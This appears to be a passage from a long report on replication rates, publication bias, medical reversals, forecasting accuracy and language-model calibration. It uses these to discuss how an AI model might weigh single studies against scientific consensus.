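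In the 2015 psychology project, replication rates also differed by original p-value and type of effect. Of the 32 studies with an original p-value below 0.001, 20 replicated, compared with 15 of the other 65. Among studies of a simple effect, such as whether one group scores higher than another, 23 of 49 replicated. Among studies of an interaction, in which the effect depends on something else, 8 of 37 did.

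| Way of sorting claims | Replication rates | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement to expect from luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six disciplines (SCORE) | 43% to 63% | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Cognitive or social psychology (2015) | 50% and 25% | 0.015 | 0.002 |
| Simple effect or interaction (2015) | 47% and 22% | 0.016 | 0.003 |
| Original p-value below 0.001, or higher (2015) | 63% and 23% | 0.034 | 0.002 |

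In these data, the strength of the original evidence predicted replication much better than the discipline did. The comparison is limited because the last three rows come from one project in one field, and 0.001 is only one of several possible cut-offs. The categories also overlap. Cognitive psychologists more often test each person under every condition, which makes an experiment more sensitive, so part of the gap between the two subfields probably comes from this difference in design.

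Sample size alone is less useful for predicting replication than it sounds. The typical sociology study in SCORE had 1,860 participants and the typical psychology study had 107, yet studies in the two disciplines replicated at about the same rate. A very large sample makes tiny correlations statistically significant, including ones caused by flaws in the data. It is probably better to ask whether the sample was large enough to detect the effect being studied.

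In SCORE, replications succeeded about as often with new data (48%) as with existing data (51%), but effects shrank more with new data. The median correlation fell from 0.28 to 0.11 with new data and from 0.13 to 0.10 with existing data. A model could reasonably discount the size of an effect from a new experiment more heavily than one from a large survey.

The evidence is weaker on whether careful methods make findings more likely to replicate. A journal has retracted a paper from four laboratories that reported very high replicability for studies with large samples and plans registered in advance. The Center for Open Science had presented the paper as a sign that low replicability isn't inevitable.

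SCORE has not produced a simple alternative to field as a predictor of replication either. Abatayo and colleagues compared many possible signs of credibility with the results of replication and the programme's other tests, and the typical correlation was only 0.08. People who read about each claim before forecasting its result did considerably better, as a later section describes, so the papers do contain useful information beyond the name of their discipline.

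These results count against the simplest way of tying trust to a field's track record, which is for a model to look up the discipline and adjust its confidence. For a recent positive finding from a single social science paper, the model should start near 50% confidence whatever the discipline, then look at the p-value, the type of effect and whether anyone has repeated the study. The same approach would help with magnesium. The newer trial's result had a p-value of 0.049, and in the 2015 psychology project only 2 of the 11 studies with original p-values above 0.04 replicated. That comparison is probably more informative than knowing the trial belongs to nutrition, although psychology experiments from 2008 are an imperfect guide to a supplement trial from 2025.

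## Whether a consensus is more reliable than the studies behind it

About half of the papers that SCORE retested held up. A model that defers to consensus mostly relies on something broader than a single paper, such as the pooled results of many studies, a clinical guideline or the shared opinion of specialists. These could be much more reliable, because unrelated mistakes mostly cancel when somebody averages the results, and specialists learn which papers to ignore. But a mistake that everyone shares remains, as it does with Condorcet's judges. We therefore can't infer how often a consensus is wrong from the replication rate for single papers. To find out, researchers have had to test pooled results and established practices directly.

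### How pooling can fail

Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson (2020) compared two estimates for each of 15 effects in psychology. One came from a meta-analysis, which combines many published studies into a single estimate, and the other from a large replication that many laboratories ran together, following a plan fixed in advance. The meta-analysis estimates were about three times as large as the replication estimates.

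Publication bias could produce a gap like this. Suppose the true effect of a treatment is 0.2 (Cohen's *d*), and 100 teams each test it on 50 people. In studies this small, the measured effect has to reach about 0.57 to be statistically significant. About ten teams will get there, mostly by luck. Journals publish all ten of those studies, but only ten of the other ninety:

| Result | Studies run | Average effect | Studies published |
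|---|---|---|---|
| Significant benefit | 10 | 0.70 | 10 |
| Anything else | 90 | 0.14 | 10 |

The published studies average 0.42, twice the true effect. A meta-analysis of them would have a margin of error of about 0.12, so it would appear to rule out the true effect. With ten times as many studies, the margin would shrink to 0.04, but the estimate would still be 0.42.

*Publication bias and the limited strength model of self-control* (Carter and McCullough, 2014) describes 74 antidepressant trials on record with the US Food and Drug Administration, of which 51% had positive results. Journals published 50 of the trials, 94% of them as positive. That makes 47 positive trials in the journals, but only about 38 of the full 74 were positive, so some papers must have presented trials without positive results as successes. The pooled effect was 0.41 in the published trials and 0.31 in the full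 set, so the literature was right that the drugs had an effect but exaggerated it by about a third.

Kvarven and colleagues thought their result undermined the value of meta-analysis. Lewis, Mathur and colleagues (2022), in *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, reanalysed the same 15 comparisons and were less pessimistic. Effects that were larger in the meta-analyses also tended to be larger in the replications, with a correlation of 0.72. Their line of best fit is

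replicated effect = 0.80 × pooled effect − 0.18

so a pooled effect of 0.6 would suggest a true one of about 0.30, and a pooled effect of 0.4 would suggest about 0.14. With only 15 points the line is a rough guide at best.

They also doubted that publication bias explains the whole gap. As a worst case, they threw out every significant positive result in 13 of the meta-analyses and pooled what was left. The average effect fell from 0.39 to 0.17, but in 8 of the 13 it was still larger than in the replication. (This assumes that the bias depends only on whether a result is significant.)

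Some of the remaining gap may come from the replications. In one of the original studies, non-Muslim students in Britain imagined meeting a British Muslim, which made them more willing to meet one in real life. When laboratories in nine countries repeated the study, 34 of the 35 sites kept Muslims as the group to imagine, although prejudice against Muslims probably varies a good deal between those countries. Two of the researchers behind the paper had seen something similar in their own work on how people learn categories. The original effect was 1.49 and their first replication found 0.17, but removing several small differences in method raised it to 0.71.

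A model can therefore learn something from a psychology meta-analysis about which effects are larger than others, but it has much less reason to repeat the reported effect sizes.

### Ego depletion

In 1998 Roy Baumeister and colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. They called this ego depletion. In the usual experiment, half the participants do a task that requires self-control and half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that requires self-control, and the first group should do worse.

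*Ego depletion and the strength model of self-control* (2010), a meta-analysis by Martin Hagger and colleagues, pooled 198 such tests and found an average effect of 0.62. They calculated that it would take 50,445 unpublished experiments with an average effect of zero to cancel the result, and concluded that so many were very unlikely to exist.

Hagger had reason to doubt the effect, because his own laboratory had trouble producing it, as he recalls in his essay *Developing an open science 'mindset'*. But many other laboratories had reported success, so he and a colleague decided to pool the published experiments. This was a reasonable way to defer to the majority, but it went wrong because other laboratories' failures were much less likely to be published than their successes.

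The 198 tests had 10,782 participants in total, or about 54 each. A study of that size needs a measured effect of about 0.55 to be significant. If the true effect were zero, the studies that reached significance in the expected direction by luck would average about 0.64, which is very close to what the meta-analysis found. This doesn't prove that all the positive results were luck. The real experiments varied in size, and because only one in 40 would succeed by luck alone, there would have to be thousands of unpublished failures. But a team that measures five unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one worked has a 12% chance of a positive result by luck.

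Carter and McCullough, who had also failed to produce the effect, reanalyzed Hagger's data. Small studies in it tended to find larger effects than big ones, as one would expect if small studies were published only when chance gave them a large effect. They extended this trend to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find, and the estimate was indistinguishable from zero. Similar methods had done well on the antidepressant trials, where they recovered an effect of 0.29 from the published trials alone, but they can overcorrect when an effect is real.

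Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2014), in *It is premature to regard the ego-depletion effect as "Too Incredible"*, defended the effect. *How to Make Nothing Out of Something* later argued that published studies have at least been through peer review, and that a critical reanalysis, which included many unpublished studies, still found an average effect of 0.43 in its broadest sample.

Further argument about the same experiments was unlikely to settle the dispute over depletion. In 2016 Hagger led a new test in which 23 laboratories followed one protocol, and it found almost no depletion effect. Defenders of the effect objected that the tasks were unusual for depletion research.

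Vohs, Schmeichel and colleagues (2021), in *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, tried to meet that objection. They asked experts on depletion to suggest tasks, and the participating laboratories rated how well each would work. They chose two procedures. In the first, people crossed out every letter "e" on a page, and then half of them had to follow a more complicated rule on the next page. Everyone then worked on mostly impossible puzzles until they gave up. In the second, people wrote a story, half of them without using the letters A and N, and then estimated quantities such as the number of seeds in a watermelon. People given the harder versions found them much more effortful, but did about as well on the later task as everyone else.

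| Evidence | Participants | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 198 published tests, pooled in 2010 | 10,782 | 0.62 |
| 23 laboratories, 2016 | 2,141 | 0.04 |
| 36 laboratories, 2021 | 3,531 | 0.06 |
| 12 laboratories, 2021 | 1,775 | 0.10 |
| 14 samples, longer first task, 2025 | 2,078 | 0.31 to 0.35 |

The 36-laboratory result had a 95% confidence interval of −0.02 to 0.14. Vohs and colleagues excluded 30% of the participants under rules they had set in advance. With everyone included, the effect was 0.08 and statistically significant. So a very small effect may well exist, as *A Multilab Replication of the Ego Depletion Effect* (2021), the source of the 12-laboratory figure, also found. These results rule out an effect near 0.62 from tasks like these.

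In the last row's study, *Revisiting Ego Depletion* (Dang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), people who spent 30 to 40 minutes on a demanding task did do worse on the next one. Baumeister's side regards the matter as closed, and *Self-control and limited willpower* (2024) had already called the effect's replicability "well established". The psychologist Michael Inzlicht, who used to work on depletion, finds the new result convincing but thinks it shows ordinary fatigue. In *Congratulations, You've Discovered Fatigue*, he points out that the theory was about brief acts of self-control, such as not eating a cookie, and that most of the more than a thousand existing studies used brief tasks. He thinks those findings need to be retested from scratch.

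Inzlicht seems right about the old studies. If a model had accurately repeated most of the published literature in 2012, it would have wrongly told people that a few minutes of self-control noticeably weakens their willpower. It would also be wrong for a model to answer now that self-control never weakens with use.

### Candidate genes for depression

In the 1990s and 2000s, reading a whole genome was too expensive for most studies. Researchers looking for genes that affect depression picked a likely candidate, such as a gene involved in handling the brain chemical serotonin, and checked whether one version of it was more common in depressed people.

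This led to a very large literature. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, a search in 2013 returned more than 1,500 articles, and researchers had tested almost 200 genes. Research groups often disagreed, so people turned to meta-analysis. Of the 26 genes with a meta-analysis, 7 had a significant result. We would expect one or two by luck alone, so an outsider might reasonably have concluded that several of the genes mattered. For the serotonin transporter gene, one meta-analysis found 9% higher odds of depression with the risky version (p = 0.007), while others found no significant difference.

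In *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, Border and colleagues (2019) took the 18 genes that researchers had studied most for links to depression, each at least ten times, and tested them in samples of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. They found no clear evidence that any of the commonly studied variants affected depression, either alone or in combination with experiences such as childhood trauma. As a group, the 18 genes were no more associated with depression than other genes. Border and colleagues also checked whether big studies measure depression too crudely to find such effects, as supporters of candidate genes had argued, and thought measurement error was unlikely to explain the result.

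Genome-wide studies of the same illness have done much better. They test variants across the whole genome without guessing which ones matter, and they use a much stricter threshold. If researchers tested a million variants that have no effect on the illness at the usual threshold of 0.05, they would get about 50,000 false positives. At the genome-wide threshold of 0.00000005, only about one such study in 20 should produce a false positive.

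*Genome-wide association study of depression phenotypes in UK Biobank* tested 322,580 people and found 17 places in the genome linked to depression. The direction of the effects held up in an independent sample. *Trans-ancestry genome-wide study of depression identifies 697 associations* (2025) used data from 688,808 people with depression and over 4 million without. Even so, its scores, which combine many variants, explained at most 5.8% of the variation in liability to depression.

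This also makes the older claims look less plausible. If hundreds of variants each have a tiny effect, none of them was ever likely to have an effect large enough to detect in a few hundred people. *Gene–Physical Activity Interplay in Depression* makes the same point about studies that claim a single gene changes how much exercise helps.

Someone who looked up the track record of psychiatric genetics as a whole would get a useless average of these two literatures. They could have worked out which one to believe from the sample sizes and the threshold.

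### How much of medicine rests on strong evidence

Medicine has the most careful reviews of any field. In *Most healthcare interventions tested in Cochrane Reviews are not effective* (2022), the source of McNeil's figures on medical evidence, Howick, Koletsi and colleagues took a random 35% of the Cochrane reviews published between 2008 and early 2021. They kept the 1,567 interventions that reviewers had compared with a placebo, usual care or no treatment and rated using GRADE.

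| Best evidence for the intervention | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| High certainty for the first main outcome | 158 | 10% |
| High certainty only for another main outcome | 31 | 2% |
| Moderate certainty | 472 | 30% |
| Low certainty | 533 | 34% |
| Very low certainty | 373 | 24% |

Only 87 interventions, or 5.6%, had high-certainty evidence, a significant benefit and reviewers who considered them effective. Reviewers had measured harms for just 37%.

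The words "according to high quality evidence" in the paper's full title matter because a low grade for the evidence doesn't show that a treatment fails. Without them, a reader could easily conclude that most treatments don't work. Suppose the evidence on one drug is compatible with anything from 40% fewer deaths to 50% more, while the evidence on another rules out any change bigger than 3%. Neither drug has a proven benefit, but only the second has been shown to make little difference. In Howick's sample, 52 of the 158 interventions with high-certainty evidence had no significant benefit, and a model has the best grounds for doubting those 52. For the 906 with low or very low certainty evidence, it should say that nobody knows yet whether they work.

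Evidence with a low grade can also be right. Experts used to recommend putting babies to sleep on their stomachs so that they wouldn't choke on their vomit, but large epidemiological studies found that this increased the risk of sudden infant death. GRADE normally starts such studies at low certainty because researchers don't assign participants at random.

### Established practices that trials overturned

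Doctors once gave many heart attack survivors drugs for irregular heartbeats, believing this would save lives. The reasoning seemed sound, since irregular beats are a warning sign and the drugs suppress them, but the practice spread before anyone had counted deaths in a proper trial. When researchers compared the drugs with a placebo, more people died on the drugs.

Vinay Prasad and colleagues (2013) reviewed the original articles published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* from 2001 to 2010 to estimate how common such reversals are. They found 363 articles that tested an established practice. Of these, 146 (40%) found the practice no better than what it had replaced, or worse, while 138 (38%) supported it and the rest were inconclusive. Diana Herrera-Perez and colleagues (2019) later searched more than 3,000 randomized trials in three leading journals and identified 396 reversals,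 or about 13%. Their percentage is lower mainly because they divided by all the trials, including those of new treatments.

The 40% is the share of tested practices that were overturned. People sometimes mistake it for the share of all medical practice that is wrong, but researchers don't pick practices at random to test. Suppose 900 of 1,000 established practices are sound, and researchers test 10% of the sound ones and 60% of the others, because doctors already doubt those. They will run 90 trials that support a practice and 60 that overturn one. The reversal rate is then 40%, though only 10% of practices are unsound. A journal that prefers surprising results would push the figure up further.

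The selection could run the other way for some practices. Funders are unlikely to pay for an expensive trial of a cheap, familiar treatment that everyone is happy with, so some bad treatments have probably escaped testing. Still, hundreds of practices became standard and then failed a good test, so adoption by most doctors is fairly weak evidence that a practice works without such a test.

### Diet studies and randomized trials

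Nutrition research has a bad reputation, largely because so much of it depends on cohort studies, in which researchers record what people eat and wait to see who gets ill. People who eat a lot of vegetables also tend to smoke less, which can mislead researchers just as smoking among coffee drinkers can. If this problem were as bad as critics think, randomized trials should often contradict the cohort studies.

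In *Evaluating agreement between bodies of evidence from randomised controlled trials and cohort studies in nutrition research* (2021), Lukas Schwingshackl and colleagues compared the results of trials and cohort studies for 97 pairs of a diet or nutrient and an outcome. The estimates of risk differed by only 9% on average. If cohort studies found that a food cut the risk of a disease by 20%, one would expect trials to find a cut of about 13%.

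Individual pairs vary widely around the average. For any one pair, the same 20% cut in the cohorts would be compatible with trials finding anything from a 35% cut to a 17% increase. The two kinds of study also agree easily when neither finds much of an effect. But most of the disagreement came from pairs that didn't compare the same thing, especially where trials tested a supplement and cohorts measured the nutrient in people's diet or blood. In a famous example, people who ate more beta-carotene had less lung cancer, but smokers who were given it as a pill in a Finnish trial had more.

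The usual advice to ignore nutritional epidemiology therefore seems too strong. A model could put moderate trust in cohort findings about foods and be much more careful with those about supplement pills. The difference matters for chatbots because so many people ask them about supplements.

### What lasting consensuses have in common

By the 1950s several studies had found much more lung cancer among smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher objected that some inherited trait might make people more likely both to smoke and to get cancer. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues replied in 1959 that if smokers had nine times the risk of lung cancer and smoking was harmless, the trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers as among nonsmokers. Nobody found such a trait. The risk also fell in people who gave up smoking, and tobacco tar caused tumours in animals.

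These kinds of evidence have different weaknesses, so together they can raise the odds of a claim much more than one kind can alone. Suppose there is a one in five chance that a method has a hidden flaw that makes it give positive results whether or not a claim is true. Positive studies using that method can multiply the odds of the claim by at most 5, however many there are, because the flaw would explain all of them. Two such methods with unrelated flaws can multiply the odds by up to 25, and three by up to 125. Starting from even odds, one method can raise the probability of the claim to at most 83%, while three can raise it to about 99%.

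Researchers tested ego depletion 198 times, but with essentially one design, and journals filtered nearly all of those tests in the same way. The evidence that vaccines do not cause autism comes from studies with several designs in several countries.

It also helps if the research groups are independent, but less than one might expect, because independent groups can use the same flawed methods. Many separate teams studying candidate genes made the same mistake because they all used small samples and a lenient significance threshold.

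A consensus also deserves more trust if it has survived serious attempts to refute it, provided that people would have heard about a successful one. The early depletion experiments looked like 198 tests that the theory had passed, but the experiments that failed to find the effect mostly went unpublished. People probably would have heard about a successful challenge to the link between smoking and lung cancer, because Fisher was famous and published his objections, and the tobacco companies had a strong reason to pay for evidence that he was right.

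I would put more weight on these features than on a count of supporters, although they are easier to see in hindsight. We remember smoking and lung cancer because the consensus held. A fairer test would be to list what specialists agreed on in 1990, have people who don't know what happened next score each item on its methods, its independence and the challenges it had faced, and then check which were later overturned. The test would also need a survey of opinion from the time, since nobody knows whether ego depletion or the candidate-gene claims ever had the 95% support that Vickers asks for.

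## Whether people or machines can tell which findings will hold up

In a similar test on single findings, researchers asked people and computer programs to predict which published claims would replicate, then checked the predictions against new data. If either can tell strong claims from weak ones, a model doesn't have to start by giving every social science paper a 49% chance of holding up. People seem to tell them apart moderately well. Earlier studies reported that machines could too, but three automated systems built for SCORE failed, and the results of a later public contest were uneven.

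### Resolution and base uncertainty

Calibration is only one part of the Brier score. To see the others, group a forecaster's predictions by stated probability. For each group, let *p* be the stated probability, *o* the share of claims that turned out true, and *w* the group's share of all claims. If *b* is the share of all claims that are true, then

Brier score = Σ *w*(*p* − *o*)² − Σ *w*(*o* − *b*)² + *b*(1 − *b*)

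The first term is the calibration error. The second, resolution, measures how well the forecaster sorts true claims from false ones. It is large if some groups turn out mostly true and others mostly false. The third is the base uncertainty of the task, which no forecaster can change. It is 0.25 if half the claims are true but only 0.0475 if 95% are, so someone who says "95%" about every claim in such a reliable field gets an excellent score without any skill.

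Suppose half of a set of claims will replicate, and four forecasters all sort the claims into the same two equal-sized piles. In the first pile 70% replicate, and in the second 30% do.

| Stated probabilities for the two piles | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 70% and 30% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 95% and 5% | 0.0625 | 0.04 | 0.27 |
| 90% and 50% | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

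The forecaster who says 95% and 5% knows as much as the one who says 70% and 30%, but exaggerates the difference between the piles and so does worse than someone who knows nothing. The one who says 90% and 50% gets the difference right but overestimates the base rate as 70% instead of 50%, which cancels the whole benefit of sorting.

Researchers often measure sorting separately with the AUC (area under the curve), the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. The last three forecasters in the table all have an AUC of 0.70.

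### Human forecasts in SCORE

Two SCORE teams collected human forecasts for 3,000 social science papers. In Replication Markets, people traded contracts that paid out if a claim replicated, so a one-dollar contract trading at 70 cents implied a 70% chance. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim following a set procedure, and the researchers combined their estimates mathematically.

Mody and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers*, could check these forecasts against only 37 replications. The markets and the discussion groups both had a median AUC of 0.76. The markets were right on 73% of the claims (68% to 76%, depending on how the team measured accuracy), and the discussion groups were right on 68% (59% to 78%).

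The Center for Open Science's announcement gave the accuracies as 76% and 78%, the top of each range. Picking the best of several measures after seeing the results makes any forecaster look better. With 37 claims, the difference between 76% and 78% is a single claim, and a method that got 73% right could plausibly have a true accuracy from 57% to 85%. The New York Times (2026) reported that experts were right about three quarters of the time on a larger set of 132 replications, which would reduce the margin of error to about 7 percentage points.

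Abatayo and colleagues compared SCORE's human and machine predictions with the outcomes and found a less favourable result, a median correlation of 0.23 with a range from −0.10 to 0.47. For a perfectly calibrated forecaster, the Brier score is the base uncertainty multiplied by 1 − *r*², where *r* is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. If half the claims replicate, the base uncertainty is 0.25, so a correlation of 0.23 gives a score of 0.237 and one of 0.47 gives 0.195. A forecaster can be right about most claims while remaining far from certain about any of them.

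Other tests of a paper are a poor substitute for replication. SCORE also checked whether papers were reproducible and whether they were robust, meaning that other reasonable analyses of the same data gave similar results. The correlations between replicability, reproducibility and robustness were 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23. Abatayo and colleagues caution that the correlation between robustness and reproducibility is probably inaccurate, because they chose papers for robustness testing partly by whether the results had reproduced. Still, a model that finds a paper's data and code in order has little evidence about whether the result will appear in new data.

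### Forecasting from a p-value and a field's history

A simple formula can do about as well as a market of experts. Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, forecast replications from two things, the original p-value and an estimate of how large the true effects in that literature tend to be. The second works as a base rate. In an invented example, some effects in a field are so small that a repeat of the same size would succeed 7% of the time, while the rest are large enough for it to succeed 85% of the time. The chance that a significant finding replicates then depends on both the field and the p-value:

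| Share of studies in the field that test large effects | Original p = 0.05 | Original p = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 56% | 83% |
| 10% | 20% | 73% |

The field makes a big difference when the original evidence is weak and a small one when it is strong.

In the real data, the estimated chance that a finding with p = 0.05 would replicate in a study of the same size was 25% in experimental economics, 22% in psychology and 10% for social science experiments in *Nature* and *Science*. A finding needed a p-value of about 0.0001 or less to have an 80% chance. Vu and Faridani stress that this doesn't mean most findings with p = 0.05 are false, because many are real effects that the original study was too small to detect reliably.

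Publication bias doesn't change these probabilities. If journals select papers by p-value, they change how many findings with p = 0.05 get published, but not the mix of large and small effects among them. Researchers still have to allow for the bias when they estimate the field's true effects.

On 70 studies that also had market forecasts, the formula had a Brier score of 0.216 and the markets had 0.220. The formula did better in economics (0.188 against 0.226), the markets did better on the *Nature* and *Science* experiments (0.190 against 0.217), and they tied in psychology at 0.243. With so few studies, the overall difference means little. Unlike the formula, the traders could read the papers, but they were also too optimistic about replication in general, so a wrong base rate may have cancelled out part of what they gained by reading.

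The newer magnesium trial had p = 0.049. If supplement trials resembled any of these three literatures, a repeat trial of the same size would have only a 10% to 25% chance of a significant result. Nobody has estimated the curve for supplements, but a model could reasonably tell users that the result is fragile.

### SCORE's machines

SCORE also paid for three automated systems, which Rajtmajer and colleagues (2026) describe in *Innovations In Machine Assessment Of Replicability*. One was a market of software traders, and the others analysed features of the papers and the structure of their arguments. The researchers designed all three to predict what human experts would say about a claim. The systems matched the spread of expert opinion modestly well but couldn't tell which claims had replicated. Experts are right about three quarters of the time, but imitating them evidently wasn't enough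 to predict replication, since a system can match how confident experts usually are without capturing their reasons for doubting a particular paper.

In one test, the software market's forecasts had almost no resolution. Chakravorti, Fraleigh and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability*, trained the traders on 402 earlier replications, using 41 features of each paper, and ran the market on 30 SCORE claims. Every final price fell between 0.61 and 0.76, so the market predicted success for all 30 claims, of which 17 replicated. The published prices give a Brier score of 0.249.

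Adding people made the prices more varied but hardly more accurate. In 2023 Chakravorti and colleagues let researchers from each discipline trade alongside the software. These mixed markets predicted 16 of the 30 claims correctly and scored 0.246. Markets with only human traders covered 15 of the claims, got 9 right and scored 0.244. In economics the human traders gave all three claims that replicated a higher price than the two that failed. In sociology one claim they priced at 0.23 replicated. Chakravorti and colleagues conclude that mixed markets mostly match or beat software alone, but the differences depend on a few claims.

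### A public contest in three rounds

In 2025 the Center for Open Science invited anyone with an automated method to predict which research claims would replicate. Teams trained their methods on results from earlier replication projects, then gave each new claim a score from 0 to 1 for its chance of replicating. According to the center's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025), teams saw details of the article, the result and, where available, the effect size and p-value for each claim. Each team could enter up to three sets of scores, and the organisers ranked it by its best set.

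| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 132, social and behavioural | 130, social and behavioural | 41, health behaviour |
| Share that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat a Brier score of 0.25 | 0 of 10 | 15 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Replication rate of the top-rated fifth | 4 points above the bottom fifth | 78% | 61% |
| Replication rate of the bottom-rated fifth | | 33% | 29% |
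| Resolution contributed by those two fifths | 0.0002 | 0.020 | 0.010 |

(The last row is calculated from the rows above it. The middle three fifths would add a little more.)

In the first round, every team did better than random guessing, which scores 0.33 on average, but worse than if it had given every claim 0.5. The machines could barely tell which claims would hold up, so any confident prediction was likely to worsen their results.

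The contest's own paper, *Predicting Replicability Challenge: Rounds 1 and 2*, reports that the median AUC rose from 0.53 in the first round to 0.66 in the second, and median accuracy from 51% to 63%. The best models matched or beat earlier attempts to predict whether these claims would replicate, depending on the comparison. But the Center for Open Science found that most scores for claims that replicated overlapped with scores for claims that failed. Scores for the failed claims still centred on about 0.5.

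Several things changed between the first two rounds, so it is hard to say what caused the improvement. The organisers released the outcomes of the first round for training, seven new teams joined, and AI models in general got better. Those first-round outcomes probably helped a good deal, because the second round's claims came from the same programme and teams could learn how often such claims replicate and which details matter.

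For the third round, the organisers switched to claims from the Replicability Project: Health Behavior. The machines could still tell which claims were more likely to replicate, though less well than before. Their calibration also got worse, and the claims with the highest scores replicated much less often than the scores implied. The Center for Open Science suggests the base rate was part of the reason. Teams had trained on claims that replicated 52% to 55% of the time, so their forecasts may have been about 10 percentage points too high for the new set.

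An error of 10 points, if it applies equally to every forecast, adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the Brier score. The third round's resolution was also only about 0.01, so a modest mistake about the base rate could cancel nearly everything the machines had gained by telling the claims apart. The teams couldn't easily have avoided this mistake, and with 41 claims, the drop from 55% to 46% could be due to chance.

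The Center for Open Science promised a fuller analysis for autumn 2026 but does not appear to have published it by early December. The center would consider automated prediction a workable way to evaluate research only if models consistently scored below 0.20. By the formula above, a score of 0.20 would require a correlation of about 0.45 between forecasts and outcomes, even with perfect calibration.

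There is also a limit to how accurately anyone can predict replications. *Evaluation of replication success* (López-Nicolás, 2026) found that with the sample sizes typical of SCORE, one original study and one replication often contain too little information to settle whether a claim replicated. Suppose half of the claims have an 80% chance of passing a replication and the others have a 20% chance. A forecaster who knew each claim's chance would still be wrong about one claim in five and score 0.16. A score of 0.20 may therefore be closer to the best possible result than it looks.

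### Weighing experimental results in biology

The contest tests whether a machine can judge a paper from its details. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) introduces EDB-Bio, a benchmark that tests whether a language model can weigh several results against each other, as it would have to under the third view of deference.

Each item has a hypothesis already known to be true or false, such as that a certain drug reduces the activity of a certain gene in one line of cancer cells. The model sees up to 16 results from other experiments. Some are closely related, such as the same drug in different cells, and some are irrelevant. The model then states the probability that the hypothesis is true. The roughly 96,000 training items cover three areas: drug effects on gene activity, genes that cancer cells need to survive, and links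 between genetic variants and human traits. The researchers made half of the hypotheses true in each area.

Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol ranked the hypotheses fairly well, with AUCs of 0.75 and 0.74. But their Brier scores were not significantly better than the 0.25 that a constant forecast of 50% would get. The hypotheses generally turned out true more often than the models' probabilities implied.

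Expecting most hypotheses about drugs to be false may be less of a fault than it seems, because only about 9% of measurements in the raw drug data are significant. A model with that expectation could have been roughly right about biology but wrong about the benchmark, where the researchers had raised the share to 50%. When Igoe and colleagues told models to start from 50%, the models' calibration improved modestly, but they ranked the hypotheses less well. Giving a model the right base rate therefore did not ensure that it combined the rate with the evidence properly.

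Training worked better. Igoe and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with 30 billion parameters, with proper scoring rules, which, like the Brier score, reward honest probabilities. The best version had a Brier score of 0.177 and an AUC of 0.82, beating both larger models at calibration and ranking. It had the advantage of 32,000 training examples from each area, far more than any replication project offers.

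The researchers then trained versions of the model on two areas and tested them on the third. Calibration carried over, but the ability to rank hypotheses did not. These versions kept 70% of the fully trained model's performance on the Brier score for drug effects, but only 26% for genetic variants. A model can learn how cautious to be from other fields, but apparently it needs some knowledge of a field to recognise good evidence in it.

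Even the finding about calibration may depend on the benchmark's design. Igoe and colleagues acknowledge that every area had the same 50% base rate, which could explain why calibration transferred. In the replication contest, the base rate varied between fields, and calibration got worse.

The models also reacted too strongly to individual results. If a new result doubles the odds a model gives to a hypothesis, the actual odds that such hypotheses are true should also roughly double. For every model tested, the actual change was smaller than the stated one. Before training, when Qwen answered without reasoning first, its changes in log odds were about eight times too large. The version with the best Brier score still overreacted, and it gave more weight to results that came early in the list. A chatbot that summarises magnesium trials one after another could have the same problem, and its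 answer could depend on which trial its search returned first.

### Combining claim-level judgement with a base rate

A rating of a claim is most useful as a likelihood ratio. In the contest's second round, 55% of all claims replicated, compared with 78% of the top-rated fifth. Being in the top fifth therefore multiplied the odds of replication by about 2.9, and being in the bottom fifth divided them by about 2.5. If machines could sort claims equally well in other fields, the same ratings would mean very different things:

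| Share of the field's claims that replicate | Chance for a top-rated claim | Chance for a bottom-rated claim |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | 9% |
| 55% | 78% | 33% |
| 90% | 96% | 78% |

The worst-rated claims in the strongest field are as likely to replicate as the best-rated claims in the middle one. A model that applied the 78% for top-rated claims to the weakest field would estimate nearly twice the real chance that top-rated claims there replicate. So a model needs field averages as well as judgements of individual claims. The averages differ too little between the social sciences to matter much, but they matter when a model moves further, for example from psychology experiments to supplements or particle physics.

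Correcting a model's estimate of the base rate is much easier than improving its ranking of claims. Retesting 100 randomly chosen claims from a new field would give the field's replication rate to within about 10 percentage points, and developers could then shift all of the model's forecasts up or down to match. Igoe and colleagues found that a simple adjustment of this kind, fitted to known answers, calibrated forecasts almost as well as training did. The adjustment doesn't change the ranking, so it can't help a model that doesn't recognise good evidence in that field, and such a model should keep its forecasts close to the base rate.

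These results also give a rough idea of when a model's objections should outweigh a published claim. That depends on the ratio of the share of errors it catches to the share of correct answers it wrongly rejects. If we treat each published claim as the majority view and the bottom-rated fifth as the model's objections, the second-round machines caught about 30% of the claims that failed and wrongly rejected about 12% of those that replicated. This ratio of 2.5 is enough to overrule a majority that is right less than about 71% of the time. It would justify doubting many single papers in psychology, but it is far below the 49 needed to overrule a consensus that is right 98% of the time.

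## How current models express strong and weak evidence, and what readers do with it

A model can judge a claim correctly and still mislead people if all its answers sound equally sure. Measurements from 2024 to 2026 suggest that models' wording often varies too little with the strength of the evidence, although newer models have replaced most of the ones researchers tested.

### Five chatbots and 50 health questions

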